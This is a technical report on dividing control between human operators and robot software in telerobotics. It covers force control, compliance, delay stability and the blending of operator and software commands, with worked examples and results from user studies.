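# Shared human and autonomous control in telerobotics, and the fallback to human operators when autonomy fails

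## Telerobots and the ways of dividing control

A telerobot is a robot that a person operates from a distance while the robot's own software does part of the work. Engineers build telerobots for places that people cannot reach or should not enter, such as the inside of a nuclear plant, the outside of a space station or a patient's abdomen during keyhole surgery. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, defines distance as any barrier between the person and the work. By this definition, a surgeon in the same room as the patient is still a remote operator, because the barrier is one of scale.

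Writers also use "telerobot" in different senses. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of the field, reserves it for machines that take goals from a human supervisor (Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*). Niemeyer and colleagues apply "telerobotics" to joystick-driven arms as well as more autonomous machines. This wider sense is more useful for comparing ways of dividing the work.

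### From the operator's hand to the robot and back

A telerobotic system has three parts. The first is the operator's station, where a person watches screens and moves an input device, such as a joystick or a jointed arm with a handle. The second is a communication link, such as a cable, radio channel or computer network, which carries commands to the robot and measurements back. The third is the robot, which has cameras, often a force sensor in its wrist, and its own computer to run the motors.

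Suppose the operator pushes the handle forward to move the gripper forward. Sensors in the handle measure the movement, and a computer converts it into a movement for the robot. The two movements can differ in size. A surgical system, for example, may shrink the hand's motion. Most systems also let the operator disconnect the handle, bring it back to a comfortable position and reconnect it. The command then travels over the communication link to the robot's computer, which works out the joint angles that put the gripper in its new place. Motor controllers drive the joints to those angles. Backes's *Supervised Autonomous Control, Shared Control, and Teleoperation for Space Servicing* describes a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that calculated the joint angles every 10 milliseconds and ran the motor control every millisecond.

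As the arm moves, the cameras record the gripper's new position and the force sensor registers any contact. The link carries these measurements back to the operator's screen and, in some systems, to motors in the handle that push against the operator's hand. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same loop for humanoid robots, where a sensor suit or a set of cameras may measure the operator's whole body.

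Delay is the time between the operator's movement and the sight or feel of its result. ROKVISS, a German robot that worked outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct link to the ground and a delay of about 20 milliseconds, short enough for the operator to feel contact forces through the handle. For the rovers on Mars, the delay is several minutes.

Backes expected a round-trip delay of about 8 seconds for an operator on Earth controlling a robot on the space station that NASA was then planning. If the robot's arm moves at one centimetre per second and its gripper touches a panel, the arm pushes on for about eight centimetres while the picture of the contact travels to the ground and the command to stop travels back. A controller on the robot that reads the force sensor every 10 milliseconds can react after a tenth of a millimetre. This difference is the main argument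 for giving the robot some control of its own.

Operators without such help tend to move a little, stop, wait for the picture and move again, which Sheridan calls a move-and-wait strategy. Force feedback does not solve the problem, because the force reaches the operator's hand seconds after the contact that caused it. The hand then gives way at the wrong moment, and the control loop becomes unstable. Sheridan reports that theory and experiment agree on this, at least for continuous feedback to the steering hand.

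### What the robot's own software does

Under position control, the robot moves to a commanded position and corrects any error on the way, just as a lift stops level with the third floor whether it carries one person or eight. Under force control, the robot maintains a commanded force and lets its position vary, as a person does when pressing a cloth evenly against a window to wipe it. In one of Backes's tasks, the robot pressed a socket onto a bolt with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, and applied a steady twist until the bolt had turned 90 degrees.

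Compliance is how easily a robot yields when it touches something. A person opening a heavy door keeps their arm loose enough for the handle to guide their hand along its arc, whereas a rigid arm moving in a straight line would strain the hinges. Engineers make robots compliant in software through impedance control or admittance control, which both relate how far the robot yields to how hard it is pushed.

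A gripper that yields to contact forces can fall short of its planned motion, as Backes's results on a hinged door show. The software planned a 30-degree swing about the hinge line and let the gripper yield to forces at the knob. With a simulated spring pulling the gripper back towards its planned path, the door opened the full 30 degrees. Without the spring, the small deviations added up and the door opened only 21.6 degrees.

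A planner can choose the movements that these controllers carry out. It starts from a goal and a model of the surroundings and computes a path to the goal that avoids collisions. People can inspect the path in advance; Backes's system let the operator save, simulate and edit automatic commands before sending them. The weakness of planning is that errors in the model carry over into the path. If a valve stands three centimetres from its position in the model, the path will be three centimetres off until it is corrected with sensor data.

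A learned policy has no explicit model of this kind. It is a neural network that turns camera images into short stretches of robot movement, usually trained on recordings of people steering robots through the task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also accepts an instruction in words. In the basic arrangement for several well-known policies of this type, including OpenVLA, Octo and π0, a person gives one instruction at the start and the robot then works alone. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reports that the newer policies handle long tasks much better than their predecessors but are brittle in open-ended surroundings, which is one reason to keep an operator available. Nobody can check a policy's whole path beforehand either, because the network produces it as the robot moves.

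### One valve, four ways to close it

Imagine a robot arm in front of a pipe, with a hand-wheel valve that needs several turns to close.

In direct teleoperation, the robot copies the operator's movements and makes no decisions itself. To turn a valve, the operator steers the gripper to the wheel by watching a screen, grips the rim, twists until the wrist reaches its limit, lets go, turns the wrist back and grips again. The robot passes any error in aim on to the valve. A practised operator can manage this well with a short delay and good force feedback. With a delay of several seconds, each new grip is slow because the operator must repeatedly move and wait.

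In shared control, the operator and the software act on the robot at the same time. The operator twists the handle to set how fast and how far the wheel turns, while the software keeps the gripper centred and gives way to sideways forces that could bend the stem. Backes ran his door task this way as well as automatically. In the shared version, the operator only rotated the hand controller about one axis, and the force controller at the knob handled the arc. In another form of shared control, the software blends its own command with the operator's into a single motion.

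In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and approves results while the software carries out each step. Turning a valve was one of six test tasks for SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled manipulator at MIT (Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*). The operator lined the gripper up with the valve's axis and signalled "open" or "close". The computer then turned it, checking the twisting force to tell when the valve could turn no further.

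Over the six tasks, supervisory control beat switches, a joystick, and a hand-held arm without force feedback. The same arm with force feedback was slightly faster than supervisory control but led to more errors. The tests had no delay, which favours manual control, so the results are encouraging for supervisory control. However, the sample was very small, with three people for each of four tasks and only one for the valve.

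In traded control, the operator and the software take turns having full control. For example, the software closes the valve as before until the twisting force rises too early, a sign that the stem has jammed. The software stops, the operator takes over the arm and works the wheel loose, and the software then finishes the job. The transfer from software to operator is called a handover, and the transfer back is called the return.

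Real systems mix these arrangements, as Niemeyer and colleagues point out. Even in the SUPERMAN valve test, the operator steered the gripper to the valve by hand before giving the computer control of the arm. The four names describe who controls what at a given moment, and one machine may use all four within an afternoon.

The arrangements also differ in what crosses the link. Direct teleoperation needs a steady stream of hand positions going out and sensor readings coming back. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's longer report on the same system, describes supervision in which the operator sends short coded instructions to a computer at the robot's end, which interprets them and returns only what the operator needs. A slow or interrupted link therefore does less harm, but the operator also sees less of what happens at the robot, which matters a good deal if they later have to take over.

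### Origins and names

Telerobotics began with direct teleoperation. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz built pairs of arms for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. Gears and cables joined the arms, carrying the operator's hand movements through the wall and the contact forces back. This mechanical connection limited how far apart the arms could be. Electrical connections removed that limit, and spaceflight then introduced communication delays.

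Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed supervisory control, in which a computer-controlled remote unit makes limited decisions under supervision from home base. They modeled this on a human supervisor who plans and checks a subordinate's work. Hill and Bliss tested the idea with an early system they built at the Stanford Research Institute, which had a computer at each end of a simulated 3-second delay. They offered three levels of supervisory control and found that the most automatic one had an advantage with or without the delay.

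Hagenow and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to JPL in the early 1970s. Software there observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and supplied suitable actions in settings where delay and poor perception ruled out direct control and robots were not reliable enough to work alone. "Shared autonomy" came almost twenty years later with ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Signals took 6 to 7 seconds to make the round trip, so operators on the ground rehearsed a task on a simulation without the delay. They then sent up the tested task, which the robot carried out using its own sensors.

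The ROTEX researchers already used "shared control" and "shared autonomy" for the same thing, and usage is still inconsistent. One earlier survey uses "shared control" when a person adjusts the level of autonomy by hand and "shared autonomy" when the system adjusts it automatically. Many authors ignore the distinction. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), for example, uses "shared autonomy" for any blending of a human pilot's actions with those of a software copilot. Hagenow and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable, and this report uses "shared control" for both. Older writers also counted shared and traded control as types of supervisory control. This report uses "supervisory control" only when the operator sets goals and approves results, which keeps the valve examples distinct from one another.

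### Where researchers use these methods, and how they test them

Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading general robotics venues for work from 2020 to 2024 and kept 195 of the 405 papers they found. Of those 195, 49 cover assistive robots, such as wheelchairs and arms for people with limited movement, 46 cover general handling of objects and 35 cover medical robots. Industry has 9 papers, space 8 and emergency response 3. So the settings engineers first developed telerobots for now account for a small share of the research, at least in these venues. The count probably understates surgery, which has its own specialist conferences.

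The user studies are small. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means there was no user study or only a demonstration by the authors themselves. Among the rest, the median was 10 participants, and most experiments lasted less than an hour. Some of the small studies used experts such as surgeons, which partly makes up for their size. A study of ten people can show a large gain in speed or comfort but reveals very little about rare failures. If all ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Results are also hard to compare across studies because tasks and measures differ. The most common measure is a workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

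In 111 of the sampled papers, the main aim is to improve the commands of someone who is already steering. Only 31 aim to free the operator for part of the task, and those are the systems that need a trigger, the event or threshold that starts a handover. Research on shared control therefore covers operators who are already steering much more than operators whom an alarm calls back from other work.

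## The operator steers and the robot controls contact force

Engineers often let the operator move a tool along a surface while the robot regulates how hard the tool presses. For example, a technician using a remote arm to swab a wall in a nuclear plant for radioactive dust has to move the swab along a path and press it against the wall with a steady few newtons. The technician can see the path on a screen, but no camera shows the force. Small position errors also affect the force more than the path. A sideways error of one millimetre makes the trace slightly crooked. If the contact force rises by 10 newtons for every millimetre the swab moves inwards, an inward error of one millimetre makes it press 10 newtons too hard, and an outward error of the same size may lift it off the wall.

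### Dividing the work by direction

Raibert and Craig developed a formal way to describe this division in *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators* (1981). They designed it for robots that ran without an operator, but it suits telerobots just as well.

A tool can move in six ways: it can shift along three axes and turn about three axes. The wall stops the swab from moving inwards, so along that axis a controller can choose the force but not the position. Nothing stops the swab from sliding, if friction is small, so along the wall a controller can choose the position but not the force. The selection matrix S records this with a 1 for each direction under force control and a 0 for each direction under position control. Let the z axis point into the wall, and list the shifts along x, y and z first, then the turns about x, y and z. For a flat swab,

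S = diag(0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0)

where "diag" means that the six numbers stand on the diagonal of a 6 × 6 matrix and every other entry is zero. The third entry puts the push into the wall under force control. The fourth and fifth do the same for tipping: the robot keeps the torques about x and y at zero, which holds the swab flat. Sliding along x and y and spinning about z stay under position control, and in a telerobot the operator can command these.

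On every cycle the controller computes

command = P[(I − S)(x_d − x)] + C[S(F_d − F)]

Here x_d and x are the commanded and measured positions, F_d and F are the desired and measured forces, and I is the identity matrix. P and C are the rules that turn position errors and force errors, respectively, into effort. Multiplying by S removes the force errors in the operator's directions, and multiplying by I − S removes the position errors in the robot's. The controller then converts the result into joint torques. Every joint contributes to both position and force control, because in general no single joint moves the tool straight into the wall.

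Raibert and Craig tested the method by pressing an arm against a table with 5 newtons while the table moved away at 6.5 millimetres per second. The arm never lost contact, and the force error stayed within 1.75 newtons except when the table started and stopped. The result matters for wiping and polishing because a bump under a sliding tool affects the force controller in the same way as a moving surface.

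*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026) describes a swabbing telerobot that follows this scheme closely. The operator was in Bristol and the arm in Genoa, with a round-trip delay below 100 milliseconds. When the force on the wrist sensor exceeds a small threshold, the software switches from free movement to a contact mode. It turns the tool until the torques vanish, so that its z-axis points straight into the surface. It then raises the force from 1 to 10 newtons over one second and measures how far the surface yields, using this to determine the surface's stiffness and choose suitable controller settings. Afterwards, the robot holds 5 newtons while the operator draws the path with a finger on a live image of the surface.

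The operator and the software can also share control of a single direction. *Bilevel shared control for teleoperators*, a NASA patent by Hayati and Venkataraman, adds weights to the selection matrices so that each direction can take its command from the operator, the software or a mixture of the two. The combined command also goes back to the automatic planner, because a planner that assumed the robot had followed the original plan would draw wrong conclusions about the result.

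### Two ways to make a robot yield

The selection matrix leaves open how a direction should behave when the tool meets something. Impedance control makes the robot act like a spring and a damper:

F = K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ)

F is the force that the robot applies at the tool, x_d and x are the commanded and actual positions, and a dot marks a velocity. K is the stiffness, in newtons per millimetre, and D is the damping, in newtons per millimetre per second. If the operator aims 10 mm behind the face of a wall and K is 0.5 N/mm, the tool stops at the wall, both velocities are zero, and the robot presses with 0.5 × 10 = 5 newtons. The operator therefore sets the force indirectly, by choosing how far behind the surface to aim. But where the wall bulges 4 mm toward the robot, the gap between the commanded and actual positions grows to 14 mm and the force rises to 7 newtons.

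Admittance control works the other way round, measuring a force and computing a movement from it. García Cárdenas and colleagues use this form for the push into the surface:

M z̈_d + B ż_d + K(z_d − z_0) = F* − F

Here z_d is the position that the software commands along z, z_0 is a rest position, F* is the target force and F is the measured force. Two dots mark an acceleration. M, B and K are the mass, damping and stiffness of an imaginary object that the force error pushes. If the swab presses with 3 newtons and the target is 5, the 2-newton error moves the commanded position into the wall until the force rises. On the 4 mm bulge, the robot backs away and the force falls towards 5 newtons again. The force settles at exactly 5 newtons only if K is zero or the software keeps moving z_0, because otherwise the imaginary spring balances a remaining force error.

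The choice of control method depends largely on the arm. Impedance control suits arms that accept torque commands and move easily when pushed. A heavily geared industrial arm that accepts only position commands needs admittance control and a force sensor. Dede and Özgören compare impedance, admittance and hybrid control for industrial arms and warn that the usual versions of all three can become unstable when the position error is large. An operator working over a delayed connection can easily produce such an error.

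### Why the force loop runs at the robot

As the space-station example showed, a delay means the robot keeps driving the tool forward after contact. How hard the tool then presses depends on the stiffness of the robot and the surface. Suppose a tool approaches a surface at 20 mm/s with a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds. Even if the operator reacted instantly, the commanded position would go 20 × 0.5 = 10 mm past the surface. A reaction time of 0.25 seconds would add 5 mm.

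A rigid robot carries out the whole 10 mm. Against a surface with a stiffness of 10 N/mm, it presses with 100 newtons. Now make the robot compliant, with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm. The robot and the surface act as two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of

1 / (1/10 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.48 N/mm

and the force is about 5 newtons. The soft spring takes up nearly all of the 10 mm, and the surface gives way by only half a millimetre.

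The surface's stiffness also barely affects how hard the compliant robot presses. Raibert and Craig used about 1,000 N/mm as the typical stiffness of a hard surface. A rigid robot would need 10,000 newtons to push 10 mm into it, so the motors would stall or something would break. The compliant robot would still press with 5 newtons.

Software compliance works only while a computer at the robot keeps recalculating the spring force, so this loop cannot run through the operator. Neither can the loop that holds a target force. With a 10-millisecond cycle, as in Backes's system, the tool travels 0.2 mm between readings, which adds 2 newtons of contact force for the rigid robot instead of 100.

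*Force-reflection and shared compliant control in operating telemanipulators with time delay* (Kim, Hannaford and Bejczy, 1992) compared two modes of control. In one, the handle pushed back on the operator's hand with the contact force, and in the other, the robot yielded to contact by itself. Six operators put a peg into a hole with delays between 2 and 4,096 milliseconds. Completion time and contact force rose much more slowly with delay when the robot yielded, and yielding also helped when there was no delay. With delays above one second, operators could do the task only when the robot yielded, which is strong evidence for that mode even with so few operators.

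### Feeling the contact through a slow link

Operators still benefit from feeling what the tool touches. In tests for *FACTR* (2025), people steered robot arms with a matching pair of hand-held arms. When the hand-held arms had no force feedback, the robot often lost contact while it tilted an object or lifted a box between two arms.

Over a delayed link, however, force feedback can make the operator and the robot oscillate. Suppose the handle returns the full contact force, the operator's hand gives way by 1 mm per newton and the surface has a stiffness of 10 N/mm. The operator presses 1 mm too far. After the delay, 10 newtons arrive at the handle and push the hand back by 10 mm. The tool follows and leaves the surface, the force disappears, the hand comes forward and the tool strikes the surface again. With a round-trip delay of half a second, this repeats about once a second.

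The loop gain is the size of the returned error divided by the size of the original error, and here it is 10. According to *Force reflection with compliance control*, a patent on this problem, the loop gain should not be much greater than 1. A compliant robot with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm lowers it to about 0.5 in this example, so each error is half the size of the last.

Engineers also analyse stability in terms of energy. A system is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in and stored. Springs, dampers and lumps of metal are passive. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that passive parts joined together form a passive whole, and that a passive telerobot stays stable against any passive surface, so the designer needs no model of that surface. Passive systems also seem to stay stable when a person holds them. Passivity is a cautious test of stability, since some systems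 that fail it are stable anyway.

With delay, the coupling between the handle and the tool is no longer passive, so the handle can return more energy than the operator puts in. Suppose the coupling acts as a spring with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm. The operator moves the handle 10 mm forward before any force comes back, and so does no work. A force of 5 N then arrives and pushes the hand back over the same 10 mm, delivering 5 N × 0.01 m = 0.05 J that the operator never put in. The motors supply this energy, and each further cycle can add more.

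Designers can restore passivity with heavy damping at both ends. For a spring coupling with a constant delay, Niemeyer and colleagues state that the damping must exceed the coupling stiffness multiplied by half the round-trip delay. With a stiffness of 500 N/m (the same 0.5 N/mm) and a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds, the threshold is 125 N·s/m. An operator who moves the handle at 100 mm/s then pushes against 12.5 newtons of drag even when the tool is in free air, which is more than twice the contact force that the handle should convey.

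Wave variables change what travels over the link. Each end sends a mixture of velocity and force:

u = (bẋ + F) / √(2b)  and  v = (bẋ − F) / √(2b)

The wave u = (bẋ + F)/√(2b) travels from the operator to the robot, and v = (bẋ − F)/√(2b) travels back, where ẋ is the velocity, F is the force and b is a constant that the designer tunes. The power passing through the system is ẋF = u²/2 − v²/2, so each wave carries part of it. A delayed wave delivers its energy late but never delivers more than the other end sent, so the link stays passive however long the delay.

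The drawback is a loss of feel. Before the first wave returns, v is zero, and the second equation reduces to F = bẋ. With b at 50 N·s/m, an operator who moves at 100 mm/s feels 5 N of resistance even when the robot is touching nothing. The same equations make a rigid wall feel like a spring whose stiffness is b divided by the one-way delay. With a delay of 0.25 s, that is 50 / 0.25 = 200 N/m, or 0.2 N/mm, which is very soft. Raising b makes the wall firmer but the handle heavier. Ideally, as Niemeyer and colleagues note, the operator would lower b in open space and raise it just before contact.

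Energy tanks track energy and leave the signals unchanged. Each end stores a number, called the tank, for the energy it may release. The operator's work on the handle fills the tank there, and any force that releases energy drains it. Messages transfer energy between the tanks, and the sender deducts it before sending, so a lost message can only reduce the total. While a tank has enough energy, the controller can apply whatever force it computes. When the tank runs low, the controller has to weaken or withhold the force. The operator therefore gets a clearer feel most of the time than with constant damping, but the force can fade even though nothing has changed at the surface.

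Letting the robot control the contact force avoids much of this trouble, because contact no longer depends on force feedback reaching the operator's hand. The operator can then rely on an image or a weak force cue.

### Trials with people

In *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 18 participants steered a robot while a neural network set its stiffness. They moved one hand in the air, and the robot copied the movement without giving them any force feedback. The network used images from a camera on the robot's wrist to set the stiffness separately for each direction, 90 times a second, between 300 and 3,000 N/m. The researchers had trained it on simulated contacts to make the robot soft in directions where its surroundings were stiff, and vice versa. While wiping a vase, for example, the robot was soft in the direction pressing into the vase and stiff along its surface.

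Each participant also worked with constant stiffness settings of 300 N/m and 3,000 N/m. Under each setting they had three attempts at wiping a marker trace off the vase, fitting a gear-shaped peg into a hole with 0.3 mm of clearance, and opening a cabinet door. An attempt failed if the emergency stop tripped or 60 seconds ran out.

| Task | Measure | Constant low stiffness | Stiffness set by the network | Constant high stiffness |
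|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a vase | Mean peak force | 61 N | 59 N | 117 N |
| | Success rate | 76% | 87% | 24% |
| Peg in hole | Mean peak force | 49 N | 33 N | 81 N |
| | Success rate | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Opening a door | Mean peak force | 41 N | 64 N | 101 N |
| | Success rate | 83% | 70% | 31% |

The network kept contact force clearly lower than the constant high stiffness did in all three tasks. Its advantage over the constant low stiffness is mainly speed: successful door openings took 15 seconds instead of 25, and peg insertions 24 instead of 35. The researchers conclude that the network is about as safe as low stiffness, but this fits the other two tasks better than the door, where low stiffness was gentler and succeeded more often. Participants rated their workload at 39 out of 100 with the network, against 49 and 52 with the constant settings.

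A well-chosen fixed setting might have produced nearly the same gain. Wang and colleagues did not test a constant medium stiffness, and they gave the wrist a medium resistance to turning in the network condition but a low or high one in the other two.

In the swabbing trial, García Cárdenas and colleagues had 20 people trace a wavy path and fill a rectangle. The median completion time was 5.4 minutes with a joystick and 2.5 minutes with the touchscreen. Mean workload was 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 when one click started a recorded motion. People can evidently steer well while a robot controls the contact force. But the trial compared input devices, and no two conditions differed only in who controlled the force, so the results don't show how much the automatic force control contributed.

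A person can sometimes control contact force better than a robot. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), an expert scanned an artificial body part from a distance, either through a robot arm or through a human follower who held the probe and copied the expert's movements. The two methods took about the same time, but the follower pressed more lightly and more steadily than the robot arm, both of which matter for a patient's comfort. Where a person can safely hold the probe, steadiness alone is therefore not a reason to use a robot.

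### Dividing the work by function

The robot can also take over a function, such as aiming the gripper, that does not correspond to a single direction of force. Abi-Farraj, Pedemonte and Robuffo Giordano (2016), in *A Visual-Based Shared Control Architecture for Remote Telemanipulation*, designed a two-armed system for sorting nuclear waste. Software keeps the first arm's gripper pointed at the object, which uses two of the gripper's six degrees of freedom. The operator controls the other four: moving closer or farther away, rolling the gripper about the line to the object, and circling the object in two directions at a constant distance. The designers chose these four so that none of them disturbs the aim. The second arm automatically moves a camera to keep both gripper and object in view. The researchers tested the system with a real input device and simulated arms, so the test shows that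 this division of control can work, but not how well people perform with it.

*A Shared-control Teleoperation Architecture for Nonprehensile Object Transportation*, by Selvaggio, Cacace and colleagues, tests shared control on a related task, carrying a loose object on a tray. The operator moves the tray, and the robot keeps the object from sliding by limiting acceleration to what friction can withstand. The robot can also tilt the tray into the movement, as a waiter does. Eighteen people carried the object back and forth between three targets as fast as they could. They used plain teleoperation, limited acceleration with a level tray, and limited acceleration with a tilting tray, each with and without forces in the handle that signalled the robot's corrections.

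The object never fell in either shared mode, and it slid much less than under plain teleoperation. Completion times did not differ significantly. Fifteen of the 18 participants preferred the tilting tray, and nine of those preferred it with the handle forces. The tilt also let the robot follow the operator's commands more closely, because a tilted tray can accelerate harder before the object slides. No participant had used the system before, and experts who knew the tray's behaviour might have needed less help.

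The robot can also regulate grip. Niemeyer and colleagues mention robots that maintain a grasp over long periods while the operator concentrates on the movement. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that adjusts a gripper's stiffness to the sideways force on it, so that the object does not slip. For heart surgery, researchers have proposed adding the measured heartbeat to the surgeon's commands, so that the instruments move with the heart and the surgeon can work as if it were still.

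### Where the division breaks

Each of these systems relies on assumptions about the object or the surface. Selvaggio and colleagues' controller requires the object's shape and its friction with the tray. At their friction coefficient of 0.3, a level tray can accelerate at up to about 2.9 m/s² before the object slides. If a spill halves the friction, the limit halves too, and a movement that the software allows can make the object slide off. García Cárdenas and colleagues measure the surface's stiffness at first touch, so the settings may be wrong after a swab slides from a rubber seal onto steel. Wang and colleagues' network uses only images, so it can miss a constraint that is out of the camera's view, such as a hidden latch. They did not test it on objects outside its training data.

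Choosing the wrong directions for force control is more dangerous than slightly misjudging the surface's angle. Raibert and Craig assume that someone has specified the directions correctly. A small error in the angle does little harm. If the real surface tilts by an angle θ from the assumed one and friction is small, a robot that holds 5 newtons along its own z axis presses on the surface with 5/cos θ newtons, which is 5.1 newtons at 10 degrees and 10 newtons at 60 degrees. But when the swab meets the side of a raised weld, the obstacle lies entirely in a direction under position control. The robot then keeps pushing with its full stiffness, as in the 100-newton example, unless it is compliant in that direction too.

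Some contacts do not fit the selection matrix. In *A General Contact Model for Dynamically-Decoupled Force/Motion Control*, Featherstone, Sonck Thiebaut and Khatib (1999) give the example of an object that touches its surroundings at two points, where the contact forces act along lines that are not parallel and do not cross. No single set of axes can separate the forces from the movements in this case. The researchers replaced the matrix with a more general description of the contact and used it to control both forces while two arms moved a 60-centimetre metal rod.

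Their method still depended on the rod staying in contact, because the separation between force and movement failed each time the rod left the surface and struck it again. In ordinary force control, a robot that loses contact can keep moving forward in an attempt to restore the force. If a swab slides off the edge of a panel, the measured force drops to zero and the full 5-newton error drives the tool forward. With an admittance damping of 0.1 newtons per mm/s and no spring term, the tool reaches 50 mm/s. Backes limited the speed of such movements, and a limit on the total distance can stop the robot altogether. A robot can also retreat from a bump so quickly that it leaves the surface. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), where people guided an arm by hand over a corrugated surface, the software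 scaled the force correction down to 40% whenever the arm was backing away.

Sensor drift is harder to notice. A wrist sensor measures the weight of the tool along with the contact force, so the software has to subtract the weight. If the software's value for the tool's mass is off by 100 grams, the measured contact force is off by up to 1 newton, and the error changes as the wrist turns. In free space, the robot creeps as if something were pushing on it. Backes's software ignored forces below a set size, which reduces the creep but also leaves small contact forces uncorrected. During contact, a sensor that reads 1 newton too low makes the robot press with 6 newtons instead of 5, while the operator's display shows a steady 5.

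## The operator and the robot steer the same motion

Many telerobots let the operator and the software command the same movement, and a program merges the two commands before the robot acts on them. The usual method is linear blending:

a = α·a_robot + (1 − α)·a_human

Here a_human is the velocity the operator asks for, a_robot is the velocity the software proposes, and a is the velocity the robot carries out. The arbitration weight α, a number from 0 to 1, is the software's share. Suppose the operator steers a gripper left at 40 mm/s while the software steers it forward at 40 mm/s. With α at 0.5, the gripper moves at 20 mm/s in each direction, or diagonally at about 28 mm/s. Switching control between person and machine is a special case in which α jumps between 0 and 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out.

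Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes blending as the de facto standard for shared control, especially in assistive wheelchairs. Blending takes almost no computation and works with any planner that can propose a motion. Much of the research is about how to choose the blending weight α.

### Choosing the arbitration weight

The simplest choice is a constant, such as 0.5 whenever the operator touches the joystick and 1 when they let go.

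Another choice ties α to the software's confidence about the operator's goal. The software first has to infer that goal, usually with Bayes' rule. Suppose two bottles stand on a table and the operator is equally likely to want either. The operator pushes the joystick in a direction that is four times as likely if they want the left bottle. The probability of the left bottle rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second push of the same kind raises it to 0.94. A common shortcut measures confidence by distance alone:

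α = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the nearest candidate goal and D is the distance at which help begins. If D is 200 mm, the software has no share at 200 mm and three quarters of the control at 50 mm. This rule fails in clutter, where the nearest object is often the wrong one.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the software's share of control using the probabilities of all the possible goals. The software estimates these from the operator's joystick input and an eye tracker. It then computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and divides it by its largest possible value. The result, Ĥ, is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, and the software's share is 1 − Ĥ. With six objects, one at 90% and the other five at 2% each, Ĥ is 0.27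 and the software has 73% of the control.

Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, consider a robot that knows its goal but may be wrong about where it is. Their example is putting a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft production. They set α to 1 minus the probability of failure, which gives

α = ½ [1 + erf(d / (σ√2))]

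where d is the distance to the expected surface, σ is the standard deviation of the error in its position, and erf is the error function from statistics. If σ is 10 mm, α is 0.98 at a distance of 20 mm, 0.84 at 10 mm and 0.5 at the expected surface. The robot therefore makes most of the long approach, and the person gains control over the last centimetre.

The distance rule instead gives the robot more control as it gets closer. The two rules are for different kinds of uncertainty. Getting closer helps to settle which object the operator wants, but it doesn't correct a wrong map. In Owan and colleagues' tests, the blended system tolerated errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as the robot could handle alone. Close to the surface, α flickered between high and low values, and a filter smoothed it.

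The researchers also extend their rule to several independent causes of failure by subtracting the product of their probabilities from 1, which looks like a mistake. With one cause at 50% and another at 1%, α is 0.995, although the chance that something goes wrong is about 50%. Multiplying the probabilities that each cause does not occur gives a weight of about 0.5, which fits the purpose better.

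The last method needs no goal and no map. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, set α by how well the two commands agree:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between them. If both commands have a speed of 40 mm/s, the rule gives the following results.

| Commands | θ | cos θ | α | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0° | 1 | 0.998 | Moves at 40 mm/s in the shared direction |
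| Perpendicular | 90° | 0 | 0.5 | Moves diagonally at 28 mm/s |
| Opposed | 180° | −1 | 0.002 | Moves at almost 40 mm/s in the operator's direction |

The curve is steep, so partial disagreement has little effect. When the operator steers 60 degrees away from the software's course, α is still 0.95 and the robot's direction changes by only about 2 degrees. To have much influence, the operator has to push at right angles to the robot's motion or against it.

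### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

Blending can steer a robot into an obstacle that both the operator and the software are trying to avoid. Suppose a post stands 30 cm ahead of a gripper, and the gripper's centre must pass at least 20 cm to one side of it. The operator and the software both command 5 cm/s forward, but the operator adds 4 cm/s to the left and the software adds 4 cm/s to the right. Under either command alone, the gripper would reach the post after six seconds and pass 24 cm to one side of it. With α at 0.5, the sideways parts cancel, and the gripper drives straight into the post.

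The agreement rule does not prevent the collision. The two commands have the same forward component, so cos θ is (25 − 16)/(25 + 16) = 0.22 and α is 0.79. The gripper drifts to the right at 2.3 cm/s and has moved only 14 cm sideways by the time it reaches the post, so it hits the post unless the operator reacts in time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the operator can back the robot out by steering directly against it.

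Trautman shows why no choice of α solves the problem in general. If the weights are similar, the robot may hit the obstacle. If the robot's weight is much larger, it overrides a safe choice by the operator. If the operator's weight is much larger, the operator gets no help. Trautman proves that blending gives the best compromise when the operator and the robot each have only one good route in view, but generally not when either has several. The argument is mathematical, without experiments.

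Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found the same failure in simulation. Their program searched for combinations of object positions and joystick movements that made a shared-control system fail. Even when the simulated operator steered almost perfectly, blending led to collisions when the operator's and the robot's commands pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. They also reproduced some of these failures on a real arm with a joystick.

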